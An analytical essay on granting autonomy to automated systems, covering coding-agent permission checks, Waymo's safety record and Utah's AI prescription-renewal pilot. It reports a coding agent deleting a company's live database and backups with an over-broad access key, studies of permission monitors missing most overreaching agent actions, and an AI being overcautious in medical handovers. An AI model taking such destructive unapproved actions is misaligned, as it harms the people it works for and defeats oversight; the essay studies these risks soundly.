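Adding manual approval on top of the automated check would cost another $1,250 and, going by the experiment, stop an extra 0.6% of dangerous commands. This is worthwhile only if a dangerous command would do more than about $220,000 of damage. A stricter automated check prevents more damage for the money. Using the quick judgement alone, the check would block 810 more harmless commands, at a cost of $1,620, but miss 6.6% of dangerous ones instead of 17%. By the same reasoning as the threshold formula, this setting is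 better if a dangerous command would do more than about $15,600 of damage.

Suppose a developer reviews each command carefully for a minute, instead of clicking through quickly as in the experiment, and catches 95% of the dangerous ones. Her time would cost $10,000, so her review is a better choice than the automated check only if the damage would exceed about $165,000. Some commands on live systems could do that much damage, and a company could limit her review to those. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

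A company can also reduce the number of prompts by running most commands in a sandbox, a restricted area where they can do only limited damage, as Codex does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which only 720 needed to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's automated check approved 713 of these and refused 7. If a person had reviewed the 720 instead, the prompts would have cost $90 at our prices, and manual approval would have cost less than no check once the damage exceeded about $660. People might also read 720 prompts more carefully than 10,000.

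Without a sandbox, busy developers may not follow a rule that requires manual approval. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval of everything, and in 31, the approval prompt had not made clear what the command would do. Because the reports cover only cases of damage, they cannot show how often each setting leads to it. But they suggest that a company should compare the automated check with the checking its developers actually do, since they may not be doing any.

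### Vague requests

The account assumes that the check works about as well in the company's own work as it did in Anthropic's tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found that auto mode missed 81% of dangerous actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous. The researchers consider this workload fundamentally different from ordinary use.

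Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later suggested a remedy in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They ran Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code, on the same kind of ambiguous request. The agents' permission checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went too far and blocked between 10% and 37% of legitimate ones.

But the checks often lacked the information they needed. A user might ask the agent to clear out old files without mentioning that it should delete only his own. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human reviewer who didn't already know the rule would have had the same trouble. Using a stronger model for the checks did not reliably help.

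Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated what the agent was allowed to change. When they reran the checks on the same actions, the miss rate fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and wrong blocks fell to 2% or 3%. The agents also behaved better, and none tried to go beyond the limits in 384 new runs with the extra sentence.

The researchers took these sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so the instructions were complete and correct, whereas real users will forget things. Even so, a sentence that takes a minute to write costs about $1 of a developer's time, and the savings from fewer wrong blocks could alone justify that. If a check blocked 37% of 10,000 harmless commands, at $2 each, it would cost $7,400, which is more than our estimate for having no check. At 3%, it would cost $600.

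### A deleted database

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent in a tool called Cursor deleted the company's live database and its backups. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had been working on a test version of the system.

The hosting company, Railway, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent decided that a deletion would help fix an unrelated problem. It found an access key on the user's machine that gave it power over everything in the account, far more than its task required. Railway's system carried out the deletion at once. *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026) reports that no person had approved the deletion and that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway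 later recovered the data.

An approval prompt might have prevented this, but judging by the testers' record, the user could easily have approved it. Railway instead reduced the damage such a mistake can do. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and Railway extended that delay to commands sent by software. If such a delay cut the damage in our calculation from $5,000 to $500, having no check would cost $500, the automated check would cost $135, and manual approval would cost $1,682, of which $1,250 is for prompts. A delay can't reverse a leak of private data, so giving agents keys with narrower powers would still be worthwhile.

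One incident cannot show how often agents do this, or whether they do it more often than tired engineers. Records of such incidents also leave out the time developers spend on manual approval, which is about 21 hours for every 10,000 prompts.

### Do users grant too little autonomy?

In February 2026, before it introduced auto mode, Anthropic argued in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have made similar arguments. All three companies profit when people use AI more, so the data deserve a close look.

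Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest, about one in every 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and didn't jump with each new model, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could already do more. It could also have come from users giving clearer instructions or taking on longer jobs, and a longer stretch of work is not necessarily a better one.

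People also grant more autonomy as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who have completed 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But people who had bad results may have quit earlier, so the experienced users' trust doesn't show that trusting the agent is justified.

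Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times a person stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is encouraging, because autonomy rose without results getting worse. But the models also improved over those months, and better models need less help, so people may have been granting about the right amount of autonomy all along.

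Anthropic also cites METR, a group that tests AI capabilities, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic says this figure is not directly comparable to the 42 minutes of Claude Code's longest stretches. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent may do five hours of human work in much less time. Whether an agent that fails half the time should work alone depends on how much harm a failure would do and how easily someone can spot it.

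So the February data are consistent with under-delegation but do not establish it. To establish it, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users more or less autonomy on similar tasks and compare the value of the finished work, including any damage. The August experiment comes closer because it tested people and the automated check on the same commands. It supports handing routine approvals to the automated check, which is a narrower claim than that agents should work alone for hours.

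The claim is even weaker outside software. In a sample of about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, nearly half were for software engineering. Claude classified the actions and judged only 0.8% irreversible, though that is about 8,000 actions. A developer can run a program to see whether it works and restore an earlier version if it doesn't, but a lawyer has to read a contract written by an agent to check it. If the agent has already sent the contract to the other side, she can't take it back.

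## What does it cost to wait for a safer system?

Nobody can undo a fatal car crash the way a developer can often undo a coding agent's mistake, so regulators have a good reason to keep driverless cars off the road until the cars are much safer than people. But people keep crashing while regulators wait, and US road crashes killed 39,345 people in 2024, or 1.20 for every 100 million miles driven, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*.

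In 2017 two researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, modelled how much harm would come from waiting for safer driverless cars. Since then Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven far enough without human drivers for us to compare some of the model's assumptions with actual results.

### The RAND model

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a simple model that compares road deaths in a future with driverless cars and one without. The user chooses how fast total driving grows, how quickly human-driven cars get safer, when driverless cars go on sale and how fast they spread. The user also chooses how safe driverless cars are at first, how quickly they improve, and whether cars already on the road can receive the improvements. The model only calculates what follows from these choices, and Kalra and Groves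 don't forecast any of them.

*The Enemy of Good*, a report published with the model, compares three rules under which a regulator could admit driverless cars: when they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average driver. Across about 500 scenarios, the 10% rule usually saved more lives in the short run. In the long run, waiting for safer cars led at best to a similar number of deaths, and at worst to more than half a million additional deaths.

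RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives one pair of scenarios:

| | Admit at 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Kalra's husband ran a driverless vehicle company, Nuro, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and said he had no influence on the work.

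### Why waiting costs so much

The lives saved in any year are roughly

deaths without driverless cars × share of miles they drive × how much safer they are

If road crashes kill 40,000 people a year, self-driving cars that drive 5% of miles and are 10% safer than human drivers save 200 lives a year. Cars that drive 80% of miles and are 90% safer save 28,800. The first few years after release therefore add little directly to the total number of lives saved, which depends mostly on how soon most people travel in very safe cars.

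The result depends on Kalra and Groves's assumptions that driverless cars improve largely by driving and that small test fleets cover too few miles to improve quickly. If so, a regulator who waits for nearly perfect cars will wait a long time.

A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. Suppose deaths would stay at 40,000 a year without the cars, and the cars' share of miles grows linearly, taking 40 years to reach 80% after an early release and 30 years after a late one, as in RAND's example.

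| Year cars become 90% safer without being on sale | Lives saved by release in 2020 | Lives saved by waiting | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 840,000 | 430,000 | 410,000 |
| 2035 | 840,000 | 580,000 | 260,000 |
| 2025 | 860,000 | 860,000 | About zero |

In the first row, an early release brings the 90% date forward to 2035. In the other two rows, it doesn't change how fast the cars improve, but waiting still leads to 260,000 more deaths in the second row because people start buying the cars 15 years later. Waiting causes almost no extra deaths only when the wait is short. Kalra and Groves found the same exception, rapid improvement without widespread use, but judged it implausible.

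### Objections to early release

One objection is that people will be driving safer cars too, which leaves fewer deaths for driverless cars to prevent. RAND's scenarios allow for this by including different trends for human-driven cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, make a related point that is harder to answer. Suppose every driverless car has automatic emergency braking and most older cars don't. The driverless cars could crash 10% less than average even if the computer drove worse than a person would in the same car. A government could then save more lives by requiring automatic braking and leaving people at the wheel.

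Having newer cars doesn't seem to explain much of Waymo's safety advantage. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. They found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

Public anger over a death early in deployment could also set the industry back. Kalra accepted this and told RAND that the right standard probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey that found people might tolerate cars four or five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe.

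The simplified model gives a rough estimate of how likely a backlash would have to be for waiting to be the better choice. Suppose a backlash kept every driverless car off the road until 2050, cutting the lives saved by 2070 from 840,000 to about 190,000. If waiting until 2040 would avoid the backlash and save 430,000 lives, releasing early is still better unless the chance of a backlash is above about 63%. But if the wait would be short, as in the last row of the table, waiting is better even if the chance of a backlash is small.

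Koopman and Widen also object that a total doesn't show who gets hurt. If a regulator admits cars that are not yet safer than human drivers, in the hope that they will improve, today's road users bear a risk for the benefit of later ones. A 10% rule mostly avoids this, since the cars must be safer than average from the start. But deaths could fall overall and still rise among pedestrians or children. In one of their invented examples, total deaths halve, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus.

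Governments have accepted something like this trade before. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags caused 320 deaths in the United States by 2009 and saved 50,457 lives by 2017. While airbags were already in use, manufacturers redesigned them to reduce the danger to the people most at risk, such as those sitting out of position.

### Waymo's record

Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

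| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

(We calculated the counts from the published percentages and differences, so they may be off by one or two.) Waymo's figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so there is no sign that passengers' safety came at the expense of people outside the car. Rear-end crashes improved least, falling by 48%, and made up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

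Three serious crashes are few enough for luck to matter. If we treat the human figure as exact, the true reduction in serious crashes could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

The human crash rate is harder to calculate accurately. Waymo's researchers take police records from the counties where it operates and divide the number of crashed passenger vehicles by the miles people drive there, excluding freeways. They count vehicles rather than crashes because one crash can involve two human drivers. If two drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing Waymo with the first figure would make it look twice as dangerous as an equally good human driver.

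The researchers also adjust for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose people have 0.1 serious crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 0.5 downtown, and do 90% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 0.14. A taxi company that does half its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 0.30. This adjustment can be large. Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, report that the company's early test areas in San Francisco were safer than the county average, but that after it began carrying passengers across the city, the human crash rate for its mix of streets was over 30% above that average.

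Many drivers never report minor crashes to the police, so the researchers assume that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raise the figure for human drivers accordingly. They make no such correction for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Other choices may favour Waymo. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and it does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and lists the crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double its total, but the reduction would still be 90%.

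### What other analysts say

Waymo's researchers have published its methods in peer-reviewed papers, and the company releases the crash lists and mileage that an outsider would need to repeat the calculation. Quartz, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* report, says analysts see two limits: the cars stay on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, and catastrophic crashes are rare, so the counts are small. Critics also want more independent evaluations, since much of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. Jefferson (2026) reports in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that a Johns Hopkins University analysis this year found that safety data across the industry remain limited and inconsistent.

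The Johns Hopkins criticism applies more to Waymo's competitors. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without both. Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that only their own company, Waymo, had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the national rate, 271 million miles of driving would lead to about 3.3 deaths. Even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on its death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely below the national 1.2. To show that its rate was half the national one, Waymo would need about 500 million miles without a death, and even if that were its true rate, it would probably have a few deaths over that distance. For now, Waymo therefore reports deaths together with serious injuries. A developer's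 simulations are weaker evidence than a record on the road, but in Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Waymo would already satisfy RAND's 75% rule for injuries in its five cities, according to its own figures, so choosing between a 10% rule and a 75% rule matters little for Waymo there. The choice could matter a lot for a company that publishes no mileage.

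Waymo's record also weakens RAND's assumption that self-driving cars need widespread use to improve. Waymo's 271 million miles are less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. But Waymo drove those miles on public roads with paying passengers, which a strict ban would have prevented.

### School buses and fire engines

Crash counts can miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In October 2025 the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating reports that Waymo's cars were not stopping. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December, saying it had already installed a software fix by mid-November.

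The fix apparently did not work well enough. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after the fix. Schools have recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one of these, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*), and the company says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). NHTSA is also investigating a separate crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

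To weigh the bus violations, we would need to know how often human drivers pass stopped buses on the same streets. Suppose each of the 25 recorded violations had a 1% chance of seriously injuring a child. The expected harm would be 0.25 serious injuries, or 2.5 if the schools recorded only a tenth of the violations. Either figure is far below the 55 serious crashes Waymo avoided. But parents may reasonably care more about a child at a bus stop than about an adult in a car. Also, a fault that remains after a recall suggests the company doesn't fully understand it. A city could keep the cars away from schools when children arrive and leave, which would lose only a small part of the benefit.

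Driverless cars also sometimes block fire engines and ambulances. California will fine companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). If a patient dies because a driverless car delayed an ambulance, Waymo's crash figures don't include the death, so a full account of expected loss would have to add it.

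### The cost of keeping the cars out

Waymo's record gives a rough estimate of the harm from delay. Waymo had 55 fewer serious crashes over 271 million miles, or about 0.2 fewer per million miles. At that rate, a city that bars 20 million driverless miles a year, a little less than Waymo has driven in Austin so far, would have about four more serious crashes a year. It would also have about 58 more crashes with less serious injuries.

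This estimate holds for a new city only if several things are true there. The first is that driverless miles replace human ones. If *M* is the number of driverless miles in millions, *d* the share that replaces human driving, *h* the human rate of serious crashes per million miles and *a* the driverless rate, then

serious crashes avoided = M(dh − a)

With *h* at 0.214 and *a* at 0.011, 20 million miles avoid 4.1 crashes if all of them replace human driving. If half of them do, and the rest are driven empty between passengers or on trips that people would have made by train, they avoid 1.9. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out the benefit, but this assumes that its miles replace human ones.

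The estimate also depends on people crashing about as often as they do in Waymo's current cities. The human benchmark for serious crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so driving the same 20 million miles autonomously would avoid about two serious crashes in a city like Phoenix and seven in one like San Francisco. That difference matters more than the uncertainty about Waymo's rate. If Waymo's true rate were three times as high as its record suggests, the average number of crashes avoided would fall only from 4.1 to 3.6.

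The cars must also drive as well in the new city as in the five cities, none of which gets much snow. Snow is common in New York, Massachusetts and Minneapolis, three of the places where politicians have recently resisted driverless cars. A company could stop running its cars during snowstorms, which would reduce the miles they drive without making those miles less safe. Black ice on a road that looks clear may be harder to plan for. The operator also has to be as good as Waymo, and a law that allows driverless cars usually allows other companies' cars as well.

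By this estimate, a city that waits one year to see results from somewhere snowy would have about four serious crashes it could have avoided, but it might learn enough to prevent a worse mistake. Waiting ten years would mean about 40 such crashes. RAND's argument about learning gives any one city little extra reason not to wait, because Waymo can keep improving its cars elsewhere.

### Rules that require a human in the car

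New York effectively bans driverless taxis. NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City* explains that state law requires a person in every test vehicle, ready to take over. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies run driverless pilots outside New York City, but dropped the plan in February, citing opposition from "stakeholders". Jefferson lists labour unions, safety advocates and a drivers' group backed by Uber among the opponents. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, adds the city's mayor and the taxi lobby.

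The rule still stood in late September 2026, when Jefferson reported that no company had approval to run driverless cars in the state and that Waymo's permit to test in New York City had expired. Two legislators had introduced a bill to ban robotaxis outright, and Waymo was funding a new group to campaign for them. Some disabled people also want the cars, because human drivers sometimes turn away blind passengers with guide dogs.

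The Minneapolis city council passed rules that would have required a paid human monitor in every driverless taxi. Supporters said the rules would protect thousands of drivers' jobs, and council member Robin Wonsley also cited the cars' physical dangers. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rules as a back-door ban. On 15 October the council voted 7–5 to override him, two votes short of the nine it needed (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026; CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). The rules are not in force, but their supporters plan to try again. Waymo was still testing in the city with people behind the wheel and had not begun carrying customers.

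Monitors would be a very expensive safety measure. At an average of 15 miles an hour, monitoring 20 million miles would take about 1.3 million hours, which at $20 an hour would cost about $27 million a year. At Waymo's current rate, its cars would have about 0.2 serious crashes over that distance. Even if monitors prevented every one, they would cost about $120 million per serious crash avoided, far more than governments normally spend to save a life. Real monitors would prevent fewer, since people pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails. They might be more useful for moving a car out of an ambulance's way. If the expense instead kept the company out of the city, as Frey feared, the four crashes its cars would have avoided would happen.

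Protecting jobs is a better reason for the rule, because driverless taxis would replace drivers. The same 1.3 million hours are about 670 full-time jobs. If the drivers found other work that paid a fifth less, they would together lose about $5.3 million a year. So if lost jobs are the city's only objection, it should let the cars in as long as it values avoiding a serious crash at more than about $1.3 million. It could also cover the drivers' lost pay by charging the company 27 cents a mile, and still have the safer cars.

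Unions may not trust a government to keep paying. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, reports that the governor's office dropped a plan to legalise driverless taxis after a union representing 70,000 drivers objected. The people who would avoid a serious crash if the taxis were allowed have no union to speak for them, because nobody can tell who they are.

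## How can a regulator extend an AI's authority step by step?

A regulator can err by approving a new system that does more harm than the alternative, or by blocking one that would have done less. The first error brings more blame, because the victims can usually name the product that hurt them. Officials rarely get medals for approving a good drug early, but in 1962 President Kennedy gave one to Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in other countries.

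People harmed by delay do sometimes protest. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. But they knew they were ill. Nobody knows whom a driverless taxi would save from a crash, so those people can't protest in the same way. A regulator who responds mainly to blame will therefore tend to be too strict, and needs another way to decide how much evidence to require.

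### How strict should approval be?

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated how strict drug approval should be for different diseases. US drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no benefit will pass. The researchers looked for the percentage that would minimize the expected harm to patients, counting both the side effects of useless drugs that pass and the illness that useful drugs would have prevented had they passed.

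The usual limit was far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. The best limit for that disease was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the usual limit was somewhat too lenient, and the best one was between 1.2% and 1.5%.

Suppose companies test 200 useless drugs and 200 useful ones, in trials large enough for 90% of the useful drugs to pass at the 2.5% limit. Suppose also that for a deadly disease, rejecting a useful drug does 20 units of harm and approving a useless one does 1, while for a mild disease, rejecting a useful drug does 1 unit of harm and approving a useless one does 3.

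| Limit on false approvals | Useless drugs passed | Useful drugs failed | Harm, deadly disease | Harm, mild disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5 | 20 | 405 | 35 |
| 10% | 20 | 5 | 120 | 65 |
| 24% | 48 | 1 | 68 | 145 |

The best limit also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. If useful drugs were much rarer, a stricter limit would be better for the deadly disease too.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that makes medical decisions. A mistake with a blood thinner is much more likely to kill than a mistake with an allergy tablet, so a regulator could ask for much more evidence before letting the AI make decisions about blood thinners. The regulator can also hand over authority in stages and check the results at each one, which limits the damage if the system performs badly.

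### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. Many people take the same medicine for years and need a doctor to renew the prescription when it runs out. In January 2026 the state began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic do part of this work. Zachary Boyd, who runs the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that regulators are in real danger of getting stuck because regulation moves slowly.

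Under the Utah Code, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can let a company use AI in ways that the law might otherwise prevent. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets the terms for Doctronic. For 12 months, the company's AI may authorise prescription renewals, which normally only licensed professionals can do, and the state's licensing division will not take action against the company for it. Patients can still sue if the AI harms them.

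The AI could at first renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It cannot start or change a treatment, or renew controlled substances such as opioids. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle, and the AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. The AI then asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, whether she has had side effects or new illnesses, and whether she takes other medicines. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal. It must pass complex cases to a doctor, as well as any case where the information conflicts or the database shows a newer dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

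Doctors check less as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy gets the prescription |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone else | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In Phase 1 the AI has no authority of its own, since a doctor approves each renewal. It gains authority in Phase 2. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a lighter second phase, with checks on only 10% of cases, but the contract requires a check on all of them.)

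These numbers look small. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, Phase 1 averages little more than one patient per drug, and some drugs may not come up at all. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review 250 cases for each class of drug, which would be a better test, but the contract sets a total of 250 patients.

Suppose a renewal by the AI is worth $30 more to the average patient than the usual route, and a serious injury costs $50,000. The AI then breaks even at one extra serious injury in about 1,670 renewals. By the 3/*n* rule, the state would need about 5,000 renewals without an extra serious injury to be confident that the AI's rate is lower than that. If each patient renews one drug, the first two phases provide only 1,250. More checks would be cheap. If a doctor needs five minutes for each at $150 an hour, 5,000 checks cost $62,500.

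A fault could also go unnoticed for some time in Phase 3. If Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 5% sample contains 50 of them. A fault that affects 1% of renewals would be absent from about 60% of such samples. The state could find dangerous faults sooner by checking every renewal of the riskiest drugs and fewer of the rest.

The contract lists what Doctronic must measure before moving on, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Utah did set pass marks for its second pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with that AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Legion would pass the first test about 89% of the time if the true agreement rate were 99%, and about 13% of the time if it were 97%. Setting a pass mark in advance also makes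 it harder for a company or an enthusiastic official to decide afterwards that disappointing results are good enough.

### The first five months

The state published a data sheet on Doctronic's first five months in May 2026. Some accounts say that doctors agreed with the AI 91% of the time and others say 97%. Both numbers come from the data sheet, but they measure different things. For every 1,000 requests, the state's percentages work out as follows:

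| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second doctor would renew | 43 |
| Neither doctor would renew yet | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals the first doctor had approved and objected to 5% of them, they would have questioned another 33.

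If the doctors' objections were sound, the AI therefore gave doubtful approvals to between 22 and 65 of every 1,000 requests. Most were probably not dangerous. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that the first doctor wanted more information in these cases, such as a laboratory result. An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, put the risk in the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk" and said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months. But doctors were checking every renewal, so this is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone.

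The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a patient's stomach ulcer, the doctor might never learn of it and so agree with the AI's wrong answer. Reviewers often fail to catch an AI's mistakes even when they have the facts. A better test would have independent doctors interview a random sample of patients from scratch, without seeing the AI's recommendation. The state has started an independent evaluation, which should help.

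Sending ordinary doctors' renewals through the same review would also be useful. If reviewers objected to 12% of those, the AI's 9% would look good. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical licensing board, reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is reassuring about Doctronic, but it suggests a problem with Legion's pass marks. If two doctors agree only about 91% of the time, an AI is unlikely to reach 98% unless its cases are easier or the reviewers defer to it.

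The AI was unnecessarily cautious in 87 of every 1,000 requests, more often than it gave doubtful approvals. The state's data sheet calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. It costs little in Phase 1, because a doctor reviews every case anyway, but it could cost more later. Suppose each unnecessary handover leads to a $39 video visit, Doctronic's standard price, and one patient in ten gives up and goes without medicine, which does $300 of harm on average. Each handover would then cost an average of $69, for a total of about $6,000 per 1,000 requests.

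Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. If tuning halved the unnecessary handovers, it would save $3,000 per 1,000 requests. Suppose one unsuitable renewal in 100 causes a $50,000 injury, so the average unsuitable renewal does $500 of harm. The change is then worth making only if it adds fewer than six unsuitable renewals per 1,000 requests. At that rate, a group of 250 patients would include only one or two, too few to notice. The state should therefore treat a retuned system as partly new and check it again.

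### The licensing board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned about the pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatments for months or years.

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list but become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer. He said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their situation has changed.

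The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. It also notes that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and concludes that the pilot already met the standard of care. But this defends only Phase 1, and the board's objection matters most for the later phases. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) similarly complained in May that human review would become occasional as the phases advanced.

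Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the resistance comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Doctors may well have such fears, but blood thinners are risky regardless. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

The evidence from before the launch also has a gap. Doctronic's proposal cited a company study of 500 telehealth visits in which the AI's main diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah should have asked for data on renewals first. A clinic could have supplied some by running the AI on the clinic's renewal requests without acting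 on its decisions.

### What ordinary prescribers know

The board's letter describes a careful doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill. In a 6 May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) asked how often renewals work that way in practice. Doctronic's AI has the pharmacy database and the patient's answers. A full medical record could add laboratory results, blood pressure readings, hospital notes and diagnoses that the patient forgot to mention.

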